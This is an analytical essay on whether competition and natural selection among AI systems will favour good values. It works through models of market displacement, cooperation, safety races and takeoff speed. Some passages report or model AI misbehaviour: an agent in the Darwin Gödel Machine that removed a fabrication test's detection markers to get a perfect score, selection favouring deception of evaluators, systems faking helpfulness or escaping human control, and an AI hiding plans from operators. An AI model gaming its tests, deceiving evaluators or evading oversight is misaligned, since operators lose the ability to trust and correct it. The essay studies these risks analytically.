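In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if there were no alignment tax, meaning the extra resources needed to make an AI system safe and faithful to its users. He distinguished work from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a guard for her children, the guard does the work, but the work serves the parent's values. AI could therefore replace human workers in nearly every job without replacing human values.

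He thinks discussions, including Alexander's, often treat two different problems as one. One is a negative-sum race, which leaves every competitor worse off than some available alternative. The fish farms are an example. Every farmer prefers $700 a month to nothing, so they would all sign an agreement to run their filters if they could enforce it. An arms race between two frightened states has the same structure. Such agreements can be very hard to enforce, but at least nobody prefers the race, and better technology for monitoring and commitment might help.

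The other problem is a true failure of strategy-stealing, in which good values are at a disadvantage even without any mutual waste. Carlsmith's main example is an agent like Shulman's Locusts, which wants growth for its own sake. Suppose a colonist could travel 1 percent faster to the next galaxy by burning an entire galaxy. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy would refuse, and so would an AI that wanted to turn everything into paperclips, because it needs the material. These two could agree not to burn galaxies. A locust would have no reason to join them, because it wants to burn galaxies to get ahead.

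If Hanson's colonists regret the resources they burn, a treaty would help them all. But if the race has gone on so long that only colonists who love speed are left, none of them would want a treaty. Coordination may therefore be able to stop the race early on but not later.

Nobody knows whether physics allows locusts any such advantage. Shulman's argument implies that it would be tiny, because everyone could travel at nearly the maximum speed without it. On Earth, the closest thing to a locust would be an automated company whose only goal is to grow.

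### Other ways to fall behind

Moral constraints are a more familiar handicap. An agent that refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying or stealing, so Hendrycks's law-breaking agents would have an edge over it. That edge depends on everyone else treating the two alike. If trading partners can tell which agent is honest, they will offer it credit and better terms, which may make up for the strategies it gives up. The constraint hurts the agent most in single encounters between strangers and in war.

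Sometimes an agent could copy a strategy but would defeat its own purpose by doing so. If the most competitive economy relied on suffering or tyranny, people who wanted to prevent those things could not adopt it, even temporarily, without causing them. Liberal democracies have competed well over the past century, but Carlsmith regards this as a small sample of possible political systems.

An AI with good values may also have vulnerable people to look after. People need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI that cares about nobody does not have to provide them. How much this matters again depends on whether the cost is fixed or grows with capital. Suppose firm A spends a fixed $5 million a year on protecting a community. Its share of the combined wealth falls from 50 percent towards a third and then stops falling, because a fixed bill becomes trivial as A grows. Supporting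 a population that doesn't grow with the economy would be a fixed cost of this kind. But this arithmetic leaves out that a rival could threaten those people to extract concessions from A, and A could not make an equivalent threat.

Carlsmith adds that some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, and that agents who reflect less may move faster. An agent that stops to consider whether its plan will cause suffering loses time to one that never considers it. The faster agent might regret its choice if it reflected, but by then it would already hold the territory.

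In discussion, Carlsmith accepted that his method makes failures easy to find, because he can choose whichever competitor would beat good values. Many bad agents will have taboos, dependants or blind spots of their own. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. His examples show that strategy-stealing does not always work. How badly it fails will depend on which competitors people create, which they have some influence over.

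### Whether values will come apart from competition

Competition has shaped the values of every creature so far. Some people expect this to end with advanced AI, because an AI system could keep its goals fixed while adopting whatever methods worked best. Assadi lists the technical reasons: AI systems need not age or die, they can store complicated goals with digital error correction, and people could reset a system that had drifted. If goals did stay fixed, competition could still move resources from one agent to another, but it would not change what the agents wanted.

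An agent has to spend time making sure its successors share its values. Suppose two lineages of AI systems start with equal resources and double them with every generation. One takes ten months per generation. The other takes eleven because it spends a month checking that the new system shares the old one's values. After 110 months, the faster lineage has doubled its resources eleven times and the slower one ten times, so the slower lineage holds a third of the total. After 220 months, it holds a fifth.

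The careless lineage's original values may not have won either, since nobody checked that they survived. Competition in this example favours a willingness to let successors want something else. But a lineage that changes completely in each generation leaves no descendants that resemble it. The most successful lineages may pass on their values closely but not perfectly. Britain's American colonies, for example, broke away but carried its language and much of its law across a continent.

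If values keep drifting like this, nobody can rely on a plan in which an AI competes for thousands of generations and then gives what it has gained to the people it started with. The risk depends largely on how much effort it takes to check each successor. If a faithful AI system can verify its successor in an hour, careless systems gain too small an advantage to matter for a very long time.

Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government (G), strong coordination among many powers (C), or a strong advantage for defence (D). If an evolutionary future (E) is unavoidable without any of them, its probability has a lower bound:

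$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G, \text{no } C)$$

Someone who puts the three probabilities at 60, 50 and 50 percent must accept an overall probability of at least 15 percent. To get that minimum below 1 percent without changing the first two figures, she would have to lower the third to about 3 percent or less. The formula doesn't measure how bad such a future would be, and it applies only if humanity survives long enough for the question to arise.

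Bostrom favoured a singleton, a single body at the top that could change the terms of competition so that eudaimonic agents prosper. Carlsmith also concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least to keep locust-like agents from arising. He is uneasy about such limits because a power that can prevent any new kind of agent from growing could also impose tyranny or stagnation.

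### Whether competition produces values of its own

In a keynote in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that human kindness, loyalty and curiosity evolved under harsh competition, so a theory that says harsh competition destroys all such traits must contain a mistake. This is almost the reverse of the arguments so far, which treat values as a luxury that competition may or may not permit.

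Millidge's first example is plankton. They drift in a fairly uniform ocean and compete fiercely for light and nutrients, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy and can't be best at everything. Also, when one species becomes very common, others do well by specialising in exploiting it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and he compares it to weaker states forming an alliance against a strong one.

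Competition can preserve variety among plankton, but plankton don't have values. To explain values, Millidge turns to cooperation. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone, but to last, it needs ways to deal with cheats. He traces affection and friendship to the benefits of mutual help, anger and envy to the need to punish people who break the rules, and play to the need to explore. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. Competing AI systems might develop something similar for the same reasons.

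A standard model from game theory shows when cooperation pays. Two agents meet repeatedly. Each earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. An agent that cheats a cooperator earns 5, but its partner then cheats in every later round. Let δ be the probability of another round after each one. Cooperation is at least as profitable as cheating when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

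which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. If the two are more likely than not to meet again, cheating loses money.

Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only when agents have roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, memories of past dealings and good communication. Cheating must also be possible, since many values exist to prevent it. Finally, the agents must be unable to calculate the best move in every situation, which is why rules like "do not steal" are useful.

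AI systems would meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could exchange information much faster, remember every past dealing and perhaps inspect one another's code. Millidge thinks they might become far more cooperative than people, to the point of merging into larger minds. But they might fail other conditions. One system could become much stronger than any other, although it would have to be far stronger still to outmatch all of them together. Systems with enough computing power might also calculate in each case whether to cooperate, and so never need a moral rule.

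Readers of the published talk questioned this last possibility most. In the repeated game above, an agent that cares nothing for its partner will cooperate because it calculates that cooperation benefits it. One reader argued that such an agent will also betray its partner as soon as the calculation favors betrayal, and that real friendship means caring about the other for its own sake. People drop learned habits that stop being useful, but evolved drives are much harder to lose. Competition among clever planners might therefore reward only cooperation that they can abandon at will.

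Another objection was that evolution could have solved the same problems differently, giving social, tool-using animals instincts very unlike human ones. Cooperation also need not include everyone. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would have nobody in it to benefit. People have cooperated mostly with others of similar power, and their treatment of other animals is a discouraging precedent for any weaker party.

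Millidge conceded much of this. He thinks that competition can produce goodness and did in human evolution, but not that it always does. He still suspects that many kinds of competition lead to cooperation, but he accepted that this cooperation might not involve people or match their current values. His own conditions suggest why. Once AI can do whatever a person can do at lower cost, people no longer have roughly equal power, and other members of a coalition gain less by including them.

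## Models of selection and how long displacement takes

Where Lewontin's conditions hold, competition will change the mix of AI systems, but the change could take a year or a century. If it takes a century, laws, technology and the competitors will have changed long before the cheaper system wins. We can calculate the time with simple models if we know how much faster one competitor grows than another.

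### A constant advantage

Suppose a new AI service has 1 percent of a market and an old one has the other 99 percent. Each grows at a constant rate, and the growth advantage s is the new service's rate minus the old one's. The ratio of their sizes gives the odds that a randomly chosen customer uses the new service. Dividing one exponential by another subtracts the growth rates, so

$$\text{odds}(t) = \text{odds}(0)\,e^{st}$$

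The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 1 when the new service has half the market. They must therefore rise 99-fold, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{s} \approx \frac{4.6}{s}$$

The new service needs about 92 months, or more than seven and a half years, if s is 0.05 a month, and about nine months if s is 0.5 a month. Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so it takes about 92 months whether the new service grows at 12 percent a month and the old one at 7 percent, or the new one grows at 2 percent while the old one shrinks at 3 percent.

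In the slower of these two contests, the new service stays small for years. It has less than 2 percent of the market after one year and 10 percent after four. It then takes less than four years to go from 10 to 50 percent, and the same time again to go from 50 to 90 percent.

A small starting share delays a service less than its size suggests, because the share enters the formula through a logarithm. A service that starts with 0.01 percent of the market needs only twice as long to reach half as one that starts with 1 percent, a share a hundred times larger. If the smaller service had twice the growth advantage, both would take the same time.

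This is the replicator equation from earlier, applied to two competitors whose fitness differs by a constant amount. The growth advantage, s, is hard to know because it does not follow from a difference in price. Suppose all the customers of the dollar lease service have two-year contracts, with renewal dates spread evenly over time. Even if every customer leaves at the first opportunity, the service will still have half of them after a year, whether its rival charges half as much or a hundredth as much. The models in this section take the growth advantage, or whatever determines it, as given, but its value can only come from data. If the estimate of s is ten times too high, the predicted time will be ten times too short.

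### When competitors keep improving

A constant advantage is also unlikely to last in an industry where every developer keeps releasing better models. Suppose instead that the leader starts out more efficient but the laggard improves faster. It helps to measure efficiency on a logarithmic scale, so that steady percentage improvement is a straight line. The leader begins Δa ahead, and the laggard's rate of improvement is higher by Δg, so the leader's edge after t months is Δa − Δg·t. Suppose that the leader's growth advantage is k times this edge, where k measures how strongly customers and investors respond to differences in efficiency. Adding up the advantage over time gives the change in the logarithm of the leader's odds:

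$$k\left(\Delta a\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta g\,t^2\right)$$

The laggard catches up in efficiency after Δa/Δg months. Its share is lowest then, because it loses customers for as long as it is less efficient. It then wins customers back and returns to its starting share 2Δa/Δg months from the start. Neither time depends on k.

Suppose that two services each have half the market, the leader's costs are half the laggard's, and the laggard cuts its costs 2 percentage points a month faster than the leader. On the logarithmic scale, Δa is 0.69 and Δg is 0.02, so the laggard's costs match the leader's after 35 months, and the laggard recovers its starting share after 69. If k is 0.1, the laggard's share falls to a low of 23 percent and reaches 97 percent by month 104.

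Over a long contest, faster improvement matters more than a fixed advantage, because its effect grows with the square of time, while the effect of a fixed advantage grows only in proportion to time.

But the laggard has to survive until it draws level. If k is 1 instead of 0.1, its share falls to about six in a million by that point, and a real company would have closed long before. The faster a market responds, therefore, the greater the current leader's advantage, because a fast improver has less time to catch up before it fails. The laggard also has to keep improving faster after it draws level. Many laggards improve quickly because they are copying the leader, and they slow down once there is nothing left to copy. In that case the two services end up equally efficient, and the leader keeps the customers it gained.

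*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that design their own successors. In its model, people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of its descendants in each generation.

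Suppose one line starts with a single program, and every program in it leaves three successors. A second line starts with a program that leaves only one successor, but all of its descendants leave four each. The second line is smaller for the first four generations and larger from the fifth, when it has 256 programs and the first has 243. Someone who compared only the first few generations would wrongly expect the first line to stay larger.

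Competition does not always raise fitness, either. If every copy is exact, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. This is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the earlier example of agents that spend money, half the agents left one copy and half left three, so the average was 2 and the variance was 1. The average rises by 0.5, to 2.5, in the next generation.

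The theorem fails when successors differ from their parents. A program could design a worse successor, which could then design an even worse one. Biologists have found a related effect, the "survival of the flattest", in experiments with viruses. A type that leaves ten offspring, only three of them viable, will lose to a type that leaves four viable ones.

Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest level a lineage can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a line of exact copies. Developers may come close to meeting the second condition, since they can keep an old model when the new one turns out worse. But fitness here means whatever people reward with computing power. If a program can gain more of it both by doing good work and by deceiving its evaluators, selection favours both ability and deception. He therefore suggests allocating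 computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. His model leaves out AI systems that communicate or change their designs in response to one another, so we can infer little from it about a market in which rivals copy each other's methods.

### Selection, learning and search

Competitors that learn may never be displaced. The economist Andrew Lo and his co-authors examine this possibility with a model in which all copies of an AI system face the same conditions at the same time.

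*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example in which an agent can either complete its task or obey a rule of conduct that gets in the way. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 percent. Copies that make the unrewarded choice leave no descendants.

A copy that always completes its task succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards obedience. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80 percent of copies complete the task and 20 percent obey the rule, although copies then succeed only 68 percent of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

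What selection favours therefore depends on what the environment rewards. In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, the best lineage ignores the rule altogether, but it dies out if it later moves to an environment where conduct sometimes counts. In most real environments, the wrong choice leaves a copy with fewer descendants rather than none, and the best mix of choices can then be different.

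Lo and Zhao (2026) use the same model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* to study how quickly a population adjusts when the environment changes. One of two actions used to succeed in 40 percent of generations and now succeeds in 60 percent. One copy in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the right mix of actions for the new conditions. The rest still have the old mix, so the population grows more slowly than it could. They simulated how many generations this lost growth takes to fall to 1 percent of its initial level.

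Selection alone takes about 145 generations to reduce lost growth to 1 percent, and the formula for a constant advantage gives nearly the same figure. The adapted lineage has an average growth advantage of 0.081 per generation, so it needs about 114 generations to rise from 0.01 percent to half the population. Lost growth falls roughly with the square of the remaining error, so the adapted lineage must reach about 90 percent of the population to reduce it to 1 percent. That takes another 27 generations, for a total of about 141.

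If the laggards can learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, and can pass on what they learn, the time falls to 22 generations. It falls to 6.2 with self-directed search, in which the laggards also produce a variant of themselves before they learn, and the variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half. Making more variants and keeping the best one helps less and less. With ten variants per generation, the time is still 3.9 generations, because no variant can close more than half the gap.

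Search also costs money. If each variant costs a twentieth as much as the learning step, making about five per generation is cheapest over the long run. A developer that cared only about speed would make as many as it could.

The population becomes efficient in all three cases. Under selection alone, the adapted lineage replaces nearly all the others. When the less efficient systems learn, they catch up before the adapted lineage can outgrow them. With the numbers above, its share of the population typically rises by only about half, from 0.01 percent to about 0.015 percent, and then stops rising because the others have become just as efficient.

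Slow learning can even delay the adjustment. If the laggards close only 1 percent of the gap each generation, the population takes 223 generations to adjust, compared with 145 if they do not learn at all. Their learning shrinks the adapted lineage's advantage, so that lineage replaces them more slowly, and they improve too slowly to make up for the delay.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The environment changes only once, every attempt to learn or search moves in the right direction, and an outside evaluator always identifies the best variant. The ability to learn stays fixed, so the model leaves out systems that get better at improving themselves. A generation is one cycle of improving an AI model and has no fixed length in years. If each cycle takes three months, 145 generations take 36 years and 6.2 generations take about a year and a half. If each cycle takes a week, 145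 generations take less than three years and 6.2 take about six weeks.

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents then approach that target as quickly as they would the right one, and they reach it sooner with more search. Their scores keep improving, but they never recover some of the growth they lose to bad behaviour.

Selection can eventually correct the evaluator's mistake if another lineage behaves correctly, but this may be very slow. Suppose the right mix is 60 percent and the evaluator aims for 55 percent. A lineage with the right mix has a growth advantage of only about 0.005 per generation. If it starts with 0.01 percent of the population, it needs about 1,800 generations to reach half, while the other agents settle close to the wrong target within about ten generations. A smaller error would take even longer to correct but would do less harm.

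A version of this problem has already occurred in a real system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score well. One agent got a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect fabrication.

### Why the cheapest system can lose

Copies of an AI model share their trained parameters and often their hardware and power supply, so a single failure can affect them all. A system that is cheap because it lacks protection against such failures may do well for a long time and still lose.

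Suppose two AI systems, Lean and Sturdy, compete over many cycles of training and deployment. In a normal cycle, Lean grows by 50 percent, while Sturdy spends some of its income on backups and grows by 40 percent. One cycle in 20, on average, brings a failure that cuts Lean to a tenth of its size and Sturdy to four fifths. Lean gains about 7 percent on Sturdy in each normal cycle, but each failure cuts the ratio of Lean's size to Sturdy's to an eighth of what it was. Lean needs about 30 normal cycles to make up for one failure, and failures come more often than that, so Sturdy eventually outgrows Lean.

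Sturdy wins even though Lean has the higher average growth. Averaged over good and bad cycles, Lean multiplies by 1.43 and Sturdy by 1.37. But growth compounds, so what counts in the long run is the expected logarithm of growth:

$$G = (1-p)\ln g_{\text{normal}} + p\,\ln g_{\text{failure}}$$

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle, and the two g's are the factors by which a system multiplies in normal cycles and in cycles with a failure. G is 0.31 for Sturdy and 0.27 for Lean, so Sturdy's growth advantage is about 0.038 per cycle.

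Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, give a lower bound for how long such a system needs to overtake a larger rival:

$$\mathrm{E}[t] \ge \frac{\ln(1/z_0)}{G_1 - G_2}$$

Here z₀ is the starting size of the eventual winner relative to its rival, and G₁ and G₂ are the long-run growth rates of the winner and the rival. The formula is the same as the one for a constant advantage, apart from the random failures. If Sturdy starts with 1 percent of the market, it needs at least 120 cycles on average to overtake Lean, or 30 years if each cycle takes three months.

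The outcome of a shorter contest depends heavily on luck. The chance of no failure in the first 20 cycles is 36 percent, and in that case Lean's odds roughly quadruple. Investors who looked only at those 20 cycles would conclude that backups are a waste of money.

Lo and Zhao find even longer delays when they simulate AI populations with many types. In three examples, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the mix that selection favours. They assume 50 AI generations per human generation, so this is 12 to 45 human generations, or at least several centuries.

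### When costly help to people survives

The same model can show whether AI systems that help people at their own expense would survive. Each copy either spends part of its income on a service to people, such as public health, or spends all of it on making more copies. The service may make people richer and better able to support AI systems, but this benefits all AI lineages, including those that never help. A lineage that helps therefore grows more slowly than those that don't, unless people treat it better.

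People could do this after a failure by restoring the copies that helped them. Help then works like Sturdy's backups, because it costs something in normal times and protects the lineage in bad ones. In the lineage that grows fastest, the share of copies that help is

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-q+h)}{2q-1}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here p is again the chance of a shared failure, and c is the part of a copy's income that the help costs. People restore a helpful copy with probability q and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − q, where q is above one half. Finally, h is the lineage's ability to recover on its own, relative to what people can do for it.

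Suppose failures happen in 2 percent of cycles and help costs 10 percent of income. If people judge perfectly and the lineage can't recover on its own, selection favours a lineage in which 20 percent of copies help. If people judge correctly 95 percent of the time, the figure falls to about 15 percent. Below roughly 86 percent accuracy, selection favours no help at all. Help also disappears once the lineage's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people can provide, however accurate people are.

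Rewards in normal times can support much more help. Selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps if the expected extra reward covers the cost. With 90 percent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 percent of normal income would cover help that costs 10 percent. AI systems can therefore afford to help people if people pay for the help, which is close to what Boudry and Cowen say about buyers. Help is harder to support when it benefits everyone but nobody in particular has a reason to pay for it.

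Lo and Zhao describe several ways the incentive to help could disappear. A lineage could invest in its own ability to recover. Once a dollar spent on this buys more protection than a dollar spent helping people, selection favours lineages that stop helping altogether. The AI population could also grow until people's limited capacity to restore systems hardly matters to any one system. And people could stop checking which systems are helpful, since checking takes effort and even those who don't check benefit from it.

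The last of these results is the least convincing guide to the coming decades. In the model, checking is an inherited trait that dies out because people who check leave fewer descendants. Real customers can change their habits within months, and a government can tax everyone to pay for inspections. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the outcome.

Punishing unhelpful systems works only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. In one example, evaluators misjudge a system 10 percent of the time. Helping people costs a system 10 percent of its income, faking helpfulness costs 15 percent, and escaping human control costs 20 percent. Genuine help wins only if the penalty takes between about 12 and 56 percent of an offender's growth. If the penalty is smaller, systems do better by openly ignoring people. Faking does better if it is larger, because honest systems are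 sometimes penalized by mistake and successful fakers never are.

If control ends and nobody rewards help anymore, the helpful systems steadily fall behind, as firm A did by spending part of its capital on hospitals every year.

The model also assumes that copies of the same type choose independently. If they all make the same choice in each generation, being mixed does not protect a lineage. Copies of one AI model often respond alike to the same situation, so restoring helpful systems after failures may support less help than the formula implies.

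Even when every parameter is known, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran one simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point with different sequences of failures. In it, AI systems did well without human support, and people prospered only if the systems became helpful enough before they became too numerous. That happened within ten human generations in 52 percent of the runs. Lo and Zhao call their results "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts", since nobody can yet estimate most of the parameters.

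### When each user's best choice slows the group

Selection also acts on how people use AI, and the use that is best for each person may be bad for everyone collectively. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares using AI as a complement, such as asking it for suggestions and then writing your own essay, with using it as a substitute, such as having it write the essay.

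Their model builds on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how skills accumulate over generations. In each generation, learners try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most of them fall short, but a few do better, and the next generation copies the best of those. AI reduces the typical shortfall, α, but it also makes people's results more alike by reducing their spread, β. With N learners, the average result and the best result, both measured relative to the person they copied, are

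$$\text{average} = -\alpha + 0.58\,\beta \qquad\qquad \text{best} = -\alpha + \beta\,(\ln N + 0.58)$$

The spread matters little to the average learner, but it matters a great deal to the best of a thousand. Suppose that without AI the shortfall is 5 and the spread is 1. In one comparison, Zhong and colleagues assume that complementary use cuts the shortfall by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent, while substitution cuts both by half. With 1,000 learners, this gives:

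| Use of AI | Shortfall | Spread | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

In a model by Zhong and colleagues, people who use AI as a substitute do best on average, so others copy them and substitution spreads through the group. But the best learner sets the standard for the next generation, and once everyone substitutes, the group advances by 1.2 per generation instead of 3.1. In their simulations, the population that adopted substitution led at first, but the one that adopted complementary use overtook it after 18 generations.

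The result depends on the kind of skill. If the shortfall without AI were 12 instead of 5, skills would decline over generations with either use of AI, but slightly more slowly with substitution. Variety helps a group most when some learners have a real chance of surpassing the person they copy.

Competition between groups can reverse the outcome. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups and let them copy habits mostly from members of their own group. A group that used AI as a complement then had time to become more successful than the others, which began to copy it. But this happened reliably only when more than about 90 percent of copying was within groups. When there was more copying between groups, substitution spread into the successful group before its advantage had built up.

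A company that keeps its working methods secret might have boundaries this strong for a while. But employees change jobs, and competitors can easily find out that a company has a chatbot write its reports. The rapid copying that lets laggards catch up with an efficient rival would also spread habits that help each user but slow everyone down.

Zhong and colleagues say that their model lacks strong empirical validation, and that researchers have often cited Henrich's original model without testing it directly. Their version has only one general AI system, whose effects on learners never change. They mention, but did not model, the possibility that AI lets people go through rounds of learning much faster. Skills could then reach a very high level before progress stalls, and by that point newer AI systems might supply the missing variety.

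## How the speed of capability growth changes the answer

A growth advantage changes market shares only while it lasts. Its duration depends on how fast capability improves and how fast rivals copy each improvement. Its effect during that time depends on how fast customers and capital move. A small advantage can win a whole market if customers switch quickly and the technology improves slowly, but it may have almost no effect under the opposite conditions.

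### Small edges, frequent edges and runaway leads

Suppose an AI company's costs are 10 percent lower than its rivals'. In an industry where costs fall by 3 percent a year, the company could adopt every other improvement more than three years late and still match its rivals. Where costs halve every six months, it could be at most four weeks late.

Slow capability growth gives selection time to favor more efficient systems, even when the differences in efficiency are small. A company that starts with 10 percent of a market and grows 1 percent a month faster than its rivals needs about 18 years to reach half.

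When capability grows fast and all companies share in the growth, a better model usually appears before many customers have switched to the last one. Selection continues, but it favours the companies that take the lead most often. Suppose two companies each have half a market, and whichever has the better model increases its share relative to the other's by 10 percent a month. If each leads half the time, their shares fluctuate around 50 percent. If one leads 60 percent of the time, its relative share grows by an average of 2 percent a month. After five years it has 77 percent of the market, although no single lead lasted long.

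The same reasoning applies to safety measures that make a developer less competitive. If costs halve every six months, a safety check that adds 10 percent to running costs sets a developer back by less than four weeks. A rule that slows its progress by 10 percent sets it back by more than two months after two years and by six months after five. So fast growth makes extra costs matter less and delays matter more. But if developers can reproduce any rival's advance within four months, a slow one never falls more than about four months behind.

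In a rapid takeoff, one project could get far enough ahead to end the contest before customers and investors had much influence on it. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a rapid one to leave many powerful parties, because commercial developers would probably license copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up.

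### Whether capability comes in jumps

How far one project can get ahead depends partly on whether capability arrives in jumps. Christiano expects it won't, because many companies are trying to make AI useful, so before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to arrive abruptly and kill everyone, debated this with him in writing in 2021.

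Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions usually come first, but he denied that their effects are proportionate. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet they do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also suggested that no earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Some abilities matter only once they are complete. An AI has reason to behave well while it can hide only most of a plan from its operators, and to act once it can hide all of it. Regulation could also keep the weaker systems off the market, so the world economy would keep growing at its usual rate until superintelligence arrives.

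Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets. Developers aim directly at useful abilities, so they should find the intermediate steps that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows what is possible, since a fairly small change to a brain produced a very wide range of new abilities.

If Yudkowsky is right, we would learn little about who wins from years of competition for customers, because the decisive system could come from a research project with no products. Steady progress on tests is some evidence for Christiano's view, but it can't settle the dispute because Yudkowsky's claim is about what each gain in ability allows a system to do.

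### Whether a gradual takeoff can produce a winner

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is usually associated with a rapid takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's view that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain such an advantage. He meant only that the project would be able to take over the world, and it might be too cautious or too ethical to try.

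He argues from military history. New kinds of ship made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He thinks that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead might be enough to do the same, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months might be.

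A project could build up such a lead even if its rivals together discover far more than it does. All projects can use published innovations, but only the leader can use the ones it keeps secret, so it can have more to work with than any single rival. It would have to keep its secrets for several years and live on investors' money in the meantime. Kokotajlo thought both were realistic. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to make a bomb, and AI companies were already going for years without a profit. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets leak more easily from an entire economy than from one company.

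The other projects might respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo doubted this would work well, because AI research depends heavily on a few gifted people who talk face to face. If such a coalition pulled ahead, it would in effect be a single project with a decisive advantage.

He later withdrew a central step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), explaining that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A hundred secret ideas amount to a year's lead over a rival that gains 100 ideas a year, but only five weeks' lead over one that gains 1,000. If a rival follows the same accelerating path a fixed time behind, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. But if most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, its rivals speed up too, and its lead in time shrinks.

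Other factors can shorten or lengthen a lead. A project that keeps its innovations to itself gives up income, and spies, hackers or departing employees may take them anyway. But a project known to be ahead attracts talent and money more easily. Its products may bring in more users and therefore more data, and a big company can lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out. Kokotajlo originally judged that these factors would on balance lengthen the lead. After the correction, he thought they would have to be very strong to offset the lead's automatic shrinkage.

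Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for example by lobbying with the help of advanced AI.

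The correction also leaves open which kind of lead wins contests. One reader suggested that it is the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo allowed that this might be so. In that case, a lead of constant length in time becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up. Another reader argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as the technology. If progress is ten times faster, a secret that takes a year to leak keeps its holder ahead by ten times as much progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he was unsure whether it outweighs the shrinking of leads.

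### When developers race for a prize

The prospect of a decisive lead can change how developers behave long before anyone has one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers must complete several steps to win a large prize. At each step, they also share a small benefit from the products they can already sell. Safe developers pay a cost at every step. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. If regulators catch them, they also lose that step's benefit.

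In one set of values, the prize is worth 10,000, the product market is worth 4 per step and safety costs 1 per step. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and face a 60 percent risk of disaster, and regulators catch them in 10 percent of steps. The model's formulas then give the following average earnings per step:

| Developer and rival | Prize 100 steps away | Prize a million steps away |
|---|---|---|
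| Safe, against a safe rival | 51 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 61 | 0.87 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 31 | 0.80 |

When the prize is near, a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, even though two unsafe developers earn less than two safe ones. A distant prize adds almost nothing to each step's earnings, so a developer does better by being safe. Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 developers who tended to imitate whoever earned more. With a 60 percent risk of disaster, unsafe developers took over in short races, while in long races most developers were either always safe or safe until a rival was unsafe.

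For a near prize, only the risk of disaster p and the speed s of unsafe developers matter. If everyone behaves alike, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

But safety spreads by imitation only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

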